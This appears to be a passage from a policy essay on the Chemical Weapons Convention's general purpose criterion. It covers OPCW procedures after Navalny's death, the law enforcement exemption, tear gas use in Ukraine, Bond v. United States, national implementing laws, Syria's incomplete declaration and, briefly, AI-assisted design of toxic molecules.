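### Who can establish the facts

On 5 March the five governments followed their public accusation with a formal request under Article IX, which lets a member ask the Council to obtain clarification from another member about a possible breach. The accused state has ten days to reply. Tarabrin called the request an abuse because he thought it demanded a confession instead of information, but he promised an answer within the time limit. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) is dated 13 March, the eighth day. By answering, Russia followed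 the Convention's procedure without conceding that the Convention covered the toxin.

France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). That was 60 days after the original request, when Article IX allows a state whose concern remains unresolved to seek a special session of the Conference. A special session needs support from a third of the members. By early December the OPCW appears to have published no finding of its own on what killed Navalny or who was responsible.

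Writing in March, De Vries thought that by going to the OPCW the five had begun a process that could establish the facts independently. He noted that governments had been reluctant to request challenge inspections and suggested a special investigation like those in Syria. But the Director-General told the Council the same day that the 2018 decision had created a standing arrangement to identify culprits only for Syria. For any other country, the member states would have to decide case by case. The Secretariat can also help a state investigate possible chemical weapons use on its own territory, but only if that state asks. Navalny died in Russia, so the request would have to come from the government under suspicion.

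This limit does not depend on the schedules. If the laboratories had reported sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, the Secretariat would still have had no standing power to name the culprit, and Russia could still have disputed the samples. Listing a chemical can make it easier to identify, but it does not give investigators access to a prison or its records.

### Who can impose consequences

In July 2026 the European Union sanctioned six people. *EU Imposes Sanctions on Creators of the Poison Used on Navalny*, a report by Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes them as creators of epibatidine. Britain then sanctioned people it linked to the development of Novichok and epibatidine, according to Radio Svoboda's *Britain Imposes Sanctions on Developers of Novichok and Epibatidine*. Governments can impose sanctions without waiting for an OPCW finding, so they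 can act faster than the organisation. But the governments that made the accusation also decided the penalty, which makes it easier for Russia to dismiss both as political.

Earlier sanctions give little reason to expect much deterrence. Honeyman and Heslop report that the European Union, Britain and the United States sanctioned a state chemical research institute in Moscow in 2020 and 2021, and that the institute had published work on epibatidine in 2013. If the five governments are right about Navalny's death, those sanctions did not prevent a second poisoning.

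Russia has lost influence in the OPCW but kept its membership rights. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Russia Fails for the Fourth Time in a Row to Join the OPCW Executive Council* (2026). Its first defeat came in 2023, before Navalny died, so the epibatidine case cannot explain all four defeats.

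The Conference could go further and suspend some of Russia's rights, as it did with Syria's in April 2021. That vote came seven years after the first findings on chlorine. By then an OPCW team had blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks, and Syria had missed the Council's deadline to remedy the situation. The OPCW has not attributed chemical attacks to Russia, and Russia has missed no such deadline, so governments that want to stay out of the dispute have an easy reason to do so.

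Russia's opponents also could not count on winning a vote to suspend its rights. Suspension needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. Eighty-seven states voted to suspend Syria's rights and 15 voted against. The motion would have failed if 46 of those 102 states had voted against it. However, a state that supports Russia for a Council seat might not defend it over a proven poisoning.

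Suspension did not make Syria's former government confess or open its records. Investigators gained access after rebels overthrew that government in December 2024, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights noted that 19 of the 26 outstanding questions about Syria's declared programme were still open at the end of June. The members apparently credited the new government for cooperating, even though it had not yet met every condition.

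The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on Russia, argues that the country has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. That is a fair criticism of enforcement, but it gives no reason to doubt that the ban covers epibatidine. The legal case for covering unlisted chemicals is strong, and even Russia has relied on it when accusing others. Amending the definition or adding both chemicals to a schedule would not fix the main weakness, which is enforcement. The OPCW would still need its members' permission to investigate and their votes to punish.

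Both disputes are also unusually easy tests of the criterion, because each began with an alleged attack. Nobody can credibly claim a peaceful purpose for dropping chlorine on a town or poisoning a prisoner. But a government that only keeps an unlisted poison can offer a purpose that sounds legitimate, and other states then have to decide whether to accept it.

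## Who decides whether a purpose is permitted

A government that keeps a poison will usually describe its purpose in terms the Convention allows, much as an AI developer might describe a dangerous project as medical research. No court has a permanent mandate to rule on such descriptions. Under Article XIV, two states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. In practice, each government judges its own purposes first. Other members can object, the Conference can adopt an interpretation by a two-thirds vote, and national courts decide criminal cases against individuals.

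The criterion can therefore prohibit too little or too much. A government can stretch a permitted purpose to cover a weapon, and a prosecutor can use the definition against someone whose conduct has little to do with chemical warfare. Governments have stretched the law enforcement purpose the most.

### What counts as law enforcement

Paragraph 9(d) of Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police forces need this exemption because tear gas counts as a toxic chemical. The Convention does not define law enforcement, and states disagree about how far the exemption extends.

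On a broad reading, riot control is only one example, and police may use any toxic chemical whose type and quantity fit the task. The word "including" supports this reading, as does execution by lethal injection, which is law enforcement but not riot control. On a narrow reading, the only chemicals police may use as weapons are riot control agents. Paragraph 7 defines these as unscheduled chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. According to Dando (2020), the International Committee of the Red Cross favours the narrow reading and expressed alarm in 2003 about police and military interest in stronger chemicals. Neither reading would let police use sarin, because the permitted uses of Schedule 1 chemicals do not include law enforcement.

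Article I adds a separate rule that members may not use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". A CS tear gas grenade that police may throw into a riot is therefore banned when a soldier throws it into an enemy trench. Without this rule, armies could have argued that a gas mild enough for civilians was mild enough for soldiers. In combat, though, tear gas makes other weapons deadlier, as it did in Vietnam, where American forces used it to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels.

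The Convention does not define "method of warfare" either. A 1975 American executive order lets the president authorise tear gas in war for limited defensive tasks, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew. The Senate required the president to keep that order when it approved the Convention in 1997. The United States therefore accepted the rule but kept its own interpretation of what it covers.

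### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They had explosives and demanded that Russian forces leave Chechnya. Three days later, Russian security forces filled the building with an aerosol that made people unconscious, then stormed it. The US State Department puts the death toll at 129 hostages, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The aerosol killed most of them.

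Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on derivatives of fentanyl. In 2012 chemists at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, reported finding carfentanil and remifentanil in samples from British survivors. Both are relatives of fentanyl, and neither is on the Convention's schedules.

Russia could argue that freeing hostages from criminals is law enforcement, which paragraph 9(d) permits, and that the militants might otherwise have blown up the building and killed everyone in it. Under the narrow reading, this defence fails because a drug that kills people or leaves them unconscious for hours does not meet the definition of a riot control agent. Under the broad reading, the defence depends on whether the chemical suited the purpose. An aerosol that killed roughly one in seven hostages seems poorly suited to a rescue, although a defender would compare that toll with the deaths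 an explosion might have caused. Critics could also argue that Russia was at war with the militants' movement, which would make the gas a method of warfare.

No international body has settled how the Convention applies to the siege. The European Court of Human Rights considered the siege in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), but under the right to life in the European human rights treaty. It accepted the decision to use the aerosol, given the threat, but found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly. The court thus treated the aerosol as a dangerous police method that officials must handle with care. Under the narrow reading of the Convention, the aerosol was a chemical weapon, and using it would have been unlawful even with better medical care.

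### The 2021 decision on aerosols

Fentanyl and related chemicals belong to a larger group that acts on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). The dispute over whether police may spray these chemicals lasted another 19 years. In a paper for the Review Conference of November 2018, Russia argued that the Convention does not regulate this use at all. This position is hard to reconcile with the "types and quantities" test, which applies to law enforcement and every other permitted purpose.

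Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to rule out the practice, and many governments supported them at the Conference in 2019. CBW Events wrote in its notes on that session that the Convention's ambiguous terms are "not there by accident". Negotiators often leave a phrase vague because a clear one would prevent agreement, and somebody has to settle its meaning later.

Law enforcement is a permitted purpose under the Convention. On 1 December 2021, the Conference decided by 85 votes to 10 that the aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision, sponsored by 52 states, is recorded in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021).

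The decision relies on the Scientific Advisory Board's finding that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and monitors their breathing, but when police release an aerosol in a theatre, it spreads unevenly among people of different ages and health, and it has to work fast. An amount that quickly disables an armed man in one part of the hall may kill a child in another. The Board also concluded that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because they act mainly on the central nervous system and their effects usually go beyond brief irritation.

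The decision does not cover other permitted purposes, so hospitals can still use fentanyl. It applies only to aerosols, which leaves open whether police could use a tranquilliser dart. The Conference also based its view on the science at the time and asked the Board to keep reviewing the subject, so it could reconsider if a much safer chemical appeared.

The decision's main practical effect is on preparation for use, because it notes that a device specifically designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol would be a chemical weapon. According to Lokmat Times, the State Department had long worried that some countries were using the law enforcement exemption to conceal offensive work on these chemicals. A laboratory that builds a fentanyl sprayer can no longer justify it to states that accept the decision by saying it is for the police.

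Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered, TASS reported. He put the number of such chemicals at about 10,000 and pointed out that they are used in farming, medicine and other fields. This last objection is weak, because the decision does not restrict those uses. His complaint about vagueness is fairer, because the decision does not fully define the group. But a list of named chemicals would have had gaps, and a manufacturer needs to know the exact boundary only if it plans to spray the chemicals on people.

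The decision does not amend the Convention, and the 85 states that voted for it were fewer than half of the members. Under the rules of treaty interpretation, a later agreement about what a treaty means carries most weight when all the parties share it. Ten states voted against the decision, including Russia, whose conduct began the dispute, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that these states may not feel constrained by it. The decision probably makes it harder for other governments to start such programmes, but it gives the OPCW no new way to find or stop one.

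### Tear gas in Ukraine

A soldier who drops a tear gas grenade on enemy troops in a front-line trench plainly has a military purpose, so nobody has to interpret "law enforcement" to judge the act. The dispute over riot control agents in Ukraine is therefore mostly about who used them.

The OPCW has published three reports on samples from the Dnipropetrovsk region, all at Ukraine's request. The table takes its findings from the OPCW (2024), the OPCW (2025) and the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), and its dates for the October incidents from The Moscow Times (2025).

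| OPCW report | Incidents | Where laboratories found CS or related compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | One grenade and the soil beside it |
| 14 February 2025 | Mariivka, 2 October 2024, and Illinka, 12 and 14 October 2024 | All the grenades collected, with soil and vegetation |
| 20 June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, soil, vegetation and, at very low levels, the remains of a drone |

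Ukrainian investigators collected the samples and handed them to OPCW teams in Ukraine. For the first report, the team interviewed four people, checked the dates and locations of photographs and videos, and examined the records of who had held the samples. Two laboratories then tested them separately. The team accepted Ukraine's account of how it had collected and stored the samples. One soldier had smelled something pungent near the grenade, and his eyes had watered for about five minutes, which is consistent with exposure to CS.

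These reports are strong evidence that CS grenades landed in Ukrainian positions, but they do not identify who used them. According to an AFP story on SpaceWar, the OPCW stressed that the first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical. The teams' task was to evaluate samples and evidence for Ukraine, and the reports refer only to "opposing troops".

The third report contains the most suggestive details. A Ukrainian guard intercepted a drone's video signal, watched its approach on a monitor and recognised power lines that cross the Dnipro river towards the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. His unit's commander shot at the drone about 30 metres from their position, and soldiers found two grenades with the wreckage. These details make a Russian attack by far the most likely explanation. However, the account relies on Ukrainian witnesses and a scene that Ukrainian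 officials controlled, so a government determined to doubt it could do so.

Ukraine has since tried to establish responsibility itself. Its investigation of the first Illinka incident became public on 17 November 2026. AP called it the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators had found a video of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. On 19 November, Ukraine notified a Russian colonel that he was suspected of ordering such attacks, the Ukrainian agency UNN reported.

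Ukraine says Russian forces have used riot control agents or other toxic chemicals about 14,000 times since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. The OPCW's published laboratory findings cover five incidents, so the larger figure depends on Ukraine's own records. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that the OPCW also confirmed that the investigation's methods met its technical standards. That supports the handling of the evidence but is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible.

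Russia denies using illegal munitions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy claimed the 79-page Ukrainian report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Even if the post were fabricated, the grenade and the laboratory results would remain as evidence. Russian sources have also undermined the denial. In 2023 Meduza reported that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian forces using tear gas grenades on Ukrainian troops, and the UK Defence Journal quotes a British minister referring to Russia's "public admission" of using riot control agents.

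Each side also accuses the other of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024 the United States made the same accusation against Russia, which the Kremlin called baseless. In July 2026 Tarabrin, the Russian envoy, told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April. He has also accused them of using riot control agents. No OPCW finding yet supports any of the chloropicrin accusations. The laboratories that tested the first Illinka samples looked for scheduled chemicals as well as tear gas, but reported only CS and related compounds.

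Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot legally be a riot control agent. A state caught using it could not claim, as it might with CS, that it was using a riot control agent to quell unrest. Without the listing, that excuse would have to be judged under the purpose test.

On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of such chemicals in Ukraine and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, as Ukraine had requested in July 2025. According to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, Western intelligence services had found that Russian forces used the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. The newspaper Izvestia reported in November that Russia expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027. If both governments mean what they say, they would benefit from an investigation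 with a mandate to examine both sides' claims and name those responsible.

### *Bond v. United States*

The opposite failure occurred in Pennsylvania. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a rash. The friend could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

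Local police took no action, but postal inspectors caught Bond on camera. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty while reserving her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The charge followed from the wording of section 229 of the federal criminal code, into which Congress had copied the general purpose criterion. Both substances were toxic, and injuring a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Bond could not rely on the quantity test, because no amount of a poison fits a permitted purpose when its owner means to hurt someone with it.

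In *Bond v. United States*, decided in June 2014, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of six. Under the division of power between the federal government and the states, the states normally prosecute local crimes such as assault, so courts expect Congress to say clearly when it wants a federal law to cover them. Roberts found no clear statement in section 229, and he considered the law ambiguous because its definition of "chemical weapon" was so much broader than the term's ordinary meaning. He argued that nobody in everyday speech would describe spreading an irritant on a doorknob as combat.

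He also worried that, under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon, because the definition includes harm to animals. He saw no need for so broad a law, since Pennsylvania could prosecute Bond for assault. The majority concluded that section 229 did not cover her crime.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had rewritten the law. In his view, the chemicals were chemical weapons because they were toxic and Bond had no peaceful purpose. He argued that courts must apply a law's definition of a term even if it differs from ordinary speech, and that a strange result does not make clear words ambiguous. He predicted that people would no longer know what the law forbade. Even if it did not cover household detergent, for example, they would not know whether it covered detergent used to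 poison a neighbourhood water fountain. The Act, he wrote, "which before was merely broad, is now broad and unintelligible". Scalia would still have freed Bond, because he thought the Constitution did not allow Congress to regulate her conduct, even to carry out a treaty.

Scalia had the better argument about the text. The definition is deliberately broad and has no exception for trivial cases. The majority's approach also brings back some of the thinking the criterion was meant to replace. Roberts looked partly at which chemicals Bond had used, and noted how little they resembled the dangerous substances in the Convention's annex. He accepted that Bond's chemicals might be chemical weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water supply, so he did not treat the annex as the limit of the law. But a court that asks whether a chemical resembles the familiar war gases will find it harder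 to recognise a new chemical weapon.

Still, Roberts was right that a burned thumb should not have led to a chemical weapons conviction. But requiring a minimum level of harm would be risky. The attackers in Salisbury were after one man, and Navalny's poisoner, if there was one, wanted to kill one prisoner, so a law limited to mass casualties or combat would not have covered either case. It seems better to keep the definition broad and rely on prosecutors to leave minor poisonings to the ordinary law of assault. American prosecutors had mostly done that, and the majority noted that most of the few other cases under section 229 involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances.

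The ruling has limited reach. Roberts doubted that the Convention covered Bond's conduct, but he expressly declined to decide what the treaty means, and his reasoning depends on American federalism. A court in a country without that division of powers would have less reason to follow him.

### How national laws copy the criterion

The Convention binds states, so prosecutors need an offence in national law to charge a person. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with very little chemical industry, and Pakistan, which has a large one, both copied the definition from Article II. The table compares Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* with Pakistan's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Ordinance, 2000*.

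| | Kiribati | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for keeping or using any chemical weapon | Life in prison or a fine of $1 million | 25 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for using riot control agents in war | The same | The same |
| Offence based on lists or categories | Making, keeping or using a Schedule 1 chemical without consent | Making, keeping or using scheduled chemicals and some others, except for permitted purposes |
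| Maximum penalty for that offence | One year in prison or a fine of $100,000 | A fine of 10,000 rupees |

Small differences in drafting change how the criterion works. Kiribati punishes anyone who acts intentionally or recklessly, so a supplier who ignored obvious signs that a customer was making weapons could be guilty there, whereas the American law requires knowledge. Pakistan's ordinance copies the Convention's "types and quantities" test but adds that an object is not a chemical weapon if a person uses it only for permitted purposes, and it requires courts to consider types and quantities when deciding what those purposes are. This could turn the test from an independent condition into one piece of evidence about intent. A factory owner with a huge unexplained stock of phosgene but no hostile plan would have a better defence in Pakistan than under a literal reading of Article II.

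Broad offences can also frighten honest chemists. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) proposed a treaty that would make chemical weapons an international crime while addressing this problem. The treaty uses the general purpose criterion to define the weapons, but it punishes only people who act "knowingly" and gives a defence to anyone who reasonably believed their conduct was lawful. It would also require states to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory, wherever the crime took place. Governments have not adopted it. The two safeguards might not have helped Bond, who knew her chemicals were toxic and could hardly have believed her plan was lawful.

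A law that copied only the schedules would avoid cases like Bond's, since neither of her chemicals is listed, and would give companies more certainty. But it could also punish some chemical weapons less severely and leave others out, as the two laws in the table show. If Kiribati repealed its main offence and kept the one based on Schedule 1, the maximum prison term for keeping sarin as a weapon would fall from life to one year, and keeping cylinders of chlorine for an attack would no longer be an offence under the Act. Pakistan's lesser offence extends beyond the schedules to most organic chemicals and to anything containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, but it too omits chlorine.

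Ordinary criminal law would fill part of the gap, because killing someone with chlorine is murder in any country. But it is much less useful before an attack. If police found a man with chlorine cylinders and a plan to release the gas, they might have to prove attempted murder or conspiracy, which would be hard if he had not yet chosen a victim and had no accomplices. Under the criterion, keeping the cylinders for that purpose is already a crime.

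Copied lists also go out of date. Kiribati's Act refers to the Convention's own annex, including later changes that bind the country, so its Schedule 1 offence covered the Novichoks once the amendment took effect. Pakistan's ordinance copies the schedules as they stood in 2000, so a new entry has no effect there until Pakistan updates the copy. But Pakistan also adopted the criterion, so someone who kept a Novichok there as a weapon in 2001 could still have faced 25 years in prison.

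## Whether inspections can find weapons work with unlisted chemicals

A law against keeping chlorine for an attack can be used to stop the attack only if someone finds out about the chlorine first. Within a country, finding out is mainly the job of the police. Internationally, the OPCW's inspectors are the only outsiders who regularly visit chemical plants, and the schedules largely determine what they check. Finding weapons work with unlisted chemicals depends mostly on other procedures, which begin only when a government reports a suspicion.

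### What a routine inspection can establish

Inspectors arrive at a plant with a mandate from the Director-General that sets out what they may verify. According to the American Chemical Society (ACS), inspections aim to confirm that declarations are accurate and to ensure that nobody diverts commercial chemicals to weapons.

Inspectors have no mandate to search generally for poisons. Suppose inspectors at a thiodiglycol plant notice drums of an unlisted toxic compound, and the manager says they are left over from a pesticide trial. The general purpose criterion applies to the drums, but the inspectors have no declared figure to compare them with and no authority to audit pesticide trials. They can ask about the drums and report any doubt that bears on what they came to verify. Anything further is up to the national authority, which may lack the legal power to pursue it.

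Inspectors take samples on only a few visits a year. They analyse them mainly with a mass spectrometer, which breaks a substance into fragments and measures their masses. Software then compares the result with reference data in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. Most of the data concern scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, though the OPCW has added some unscheduled chemicals, such as riot control agents. If the database has no entry for a substance, the comparison cannot identify it.

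Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what inspectors search for, because an instrument that could identify every substance in a plant would also expose trade secrets. Specialist laboratories can search for many more substances when a government gives them a sample and a reason to examine it, as the European laboratories did after Navalny's death.

A small programme is also unlikely to appear in any declaration. Sites must report unlisted organic chemicals only at tonnages that a factory would reach, so a laboratory has nothing to report, whatever its purpose. Requiring every laboratory to declare its unlisted poisons would bring in cancer researchers, pesticide companies and university chemistry departments worldwide. The Secretariat already struggles with late and incomplete declarations from about 5,500 sites, and would have little chance of spotting a weapon-maker among so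 many more.

### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Convention sets out procedures for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle, including suspicions about unlisted chemicals. The mildest is a request for clarification, which the five European governments used over epibatidine. The Council must tell all members about such a request, and a state under suspicion can also ask the Council to help resolve the matter. If the accused state's answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can have the Director-General convene experts to examine the available information. This procedure does not give the experts access to the suspected site.

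A challenge inspection can reach sites that work with unlisted chemicals. The requesting state can name any facility or location on another member's territory or under its control, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*. The accused state has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and the FAS copy of the Verification Annex requires the team to arrive "in the minimum time possible". The accused state may propose a different boundary for the inspection, but it must let the team inside the area originally requested within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

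Under rules called managed access, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. In the five years after the Convention took effect, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection there. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help but did not request an inspection in Russia. The 55 members that wanted an explanation of Navalny's first poisoning did not request an inspection either.

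The usual explanations for this are the risks to the government that requests an inspection. It has to say where the inspectors should go and what it suspects, which may reveal what its intelligence services know and how they learned it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military laboratories. The Council may consider whether a request was abusive and whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. The Council's power to block an inspection does not explain this, because an accused state would need 31 of the 41 votes to stop one.

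Governments also have alternatives under their own control, such as private talks, public accusations and sanctions. After nearly thirty years without a challenge inspection, the first request would be a much graver accusation than the negotiators intended.

The American, British and French air strikes on Syria in April 2018 show how strongly states can prefer other measures to challenge inspections. A week after the attack on Douma, the three countries bombed sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions why they chose one of the targets. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and had reported no breach.

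An inspection could have tested the allies' claims about the sites without destroying evidence. It would not have stopped helicopters from dropping chlorine, which was the more urgent problem. The inspectors would also have needed safe passage through a war zone. The Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus on the day of the strikes but could not get into Douma for another week. Still, the allies would have lost little by requesting an inspection, since a refusal would have put Syria in open breach of Article IX.

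### The teams improvised for Syria

The OPCW dealt with Syria mainly through bodies that the Convention does not mention. OPCW members and the UN created these bodies one at a time, as each investigation reached the limits of its mandate.

| Body | Created | Question it had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014, by the Director-General | Has anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons? |
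| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014, by the Director-General | Has Syria declared its whole programme? |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015, by the Security Council | Who carried out the attacks that the mission confirmed? |
| Investigation and Identification Team | 2018, by the Conference | Who carried out the attacks on which the joint mechanism had not reported? |

The first two teams relied on the cooperation of the government they were investigating. The Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* says the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate was narrow because that government, which did not want the mission to identify culprits, requested it. The joint mechanism could identify them until Russia ended its work.

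These teams could investigate unlisted chemicals as readily as listed ones, so chlorine's absence from the schedules did not limit them. But assembling all their mandates took four years. In June 2025 the Secretariat moved the work of its own three teams into a single Office of Special Missions. This preserves their expertise, although members would still have to approve any attempt to identify culprits elsewhere.

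### What Syria left out

Syria's declaration is the best available test of whether inspectors can find what a government hides. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of warfare agents and precursors. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed, and the Secretariat has verified that all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed, according to the OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (January 2026).

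The Declaration Assessment Team soon found that the declaration did not match the evidence. It opened 26 questions about the programme, and only seven had been resolved by January 2026. CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World* lists undeclared research, unknown quantities of weapons that Syria had produced or filled, and significant quantities of missing agents, precursors or munitions. In one case, Syria said it had never used a particular plant to make chemical weapons, but the Secretariat concluded that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there.

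The inspectors could therefore tell that the declaration was false, and for more than eleven years the Secretariat refused to call it accurate and complete. The inspectors could not determine where the missing weapons were or force the government to produce them. They could check the official account against samples, documents and interviews, but they needed the government's help to find a depot it had never mentioned.

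That help came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might be linked to them. If all of these proved relevant, the old government would have declared only about one site in five, though some will probably prove irrelevant. By January 2026 the Secretariat had visited 15 of the suspected sites and four of the declared ones. It had taken ten samples and collected more than 6,000 documents, and it thought at least two of the sites it visited might need to be declared.

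The search in Syria was difficult even with a cooperative government. Samples from corroded, buried barrels did contain a warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. But although the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers, they said that only 11 of the 23 people the Secretariat wanted to interview were available. Some sites were too dangerous to enter without special preparation. Then, on 17 March 2026, the OPCW had to evacuate its team because of the American and Israeli war against Iran (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

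In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, Newsday reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, according to the UN summary of the meeting. That attack killed about 1,400 people and led Syria to join the Convention.

Russia's delegate complained to the Security Council that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame without a proper investigation. Some caution is reasonable, because Assad's enemies had controlled the country for 17 months by then and had an interest in discrediting him. But the Secretariat had questioned Syria's declaration since 2014, long before his enemies could have planted anything, and had found that the undeclared parts of the programme included munitions. Analysis of the weapons and the captured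 documents should help establish who made the weapons and when.

The schedules had little to do with the failure to find these weapons earlier. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and Syria had to declare all its chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals were listed, but the old government left some out. The change of government led inspectors to the sites within a year and a half, which adding chemicals to the schedules would not have done.

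On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored the rights that Syria had lost in 2021. Syria had been the first member to have its rights suspended in this way (Newsday, 2026). The Conference had made restoration conditional on a report from the Director-General that Syria had completed all the measures the Council required (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus although 19 questions were still open (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

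This was a sensible reward for opening sites and records, and insisting on a perfect declaration first might have been futile. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. Israeli air strikes had destroyed some of the remains, and may have destroyed the evidence of what Syria once had. Members may lose interest before inspectors have visited the other sites. China has already urged the Security Council to close the matter quickly.

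### A search without money

Syria destroyed 42 bombs under verification in August 2026, the first such work there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Two months later, Gregory Koblentz, who had found the gaps in the Novichok listing with Stefano Costanzi, warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the rest of the work was in danger and reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself had described the affected agencies as directly advancing American national security.

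In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that a budget shortfall might force the organisation to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria, Deutsch reported. Germany had just given €1.4 million for the Syrian work, according to *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria* (Hadawe, 2026). The gift equalled roughly 7 per cent of the shortfall.

The timing is especially bad because the inspectors finally have a government willing to show them around. A pause would leave any undiscovered weapons in a country where armed groups still operate, and witnesses and papers may be harder to find later. No change to the Convention's definitions could prevent such pauses, because investigations of undeclared sites are expensive and irregular, and an organisation short of money can postpone them more easily than it can stop paying its permanent staff.

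### Toxic molecules designed with AI

AI has made it easier to think of poisons that no list contains. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a model that normally helped to design medicines. When they directed it towards toxic molecules, it proposed about 40,000 in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known warfare agents, and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than any of the known agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

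A predicted molecule is only the first step towards a usable weapon. The prediction may be wrong, especially for a molecule unlike those the model was trained on. Someone must then find a way to make the substance, make enough of it without being poisoned, keep it stable and deliver it to a victim. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and an agent known since the 1930s, but its sarin was impure and its method of release was crude. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but purer sarin, released more effectively, would have killed many more.

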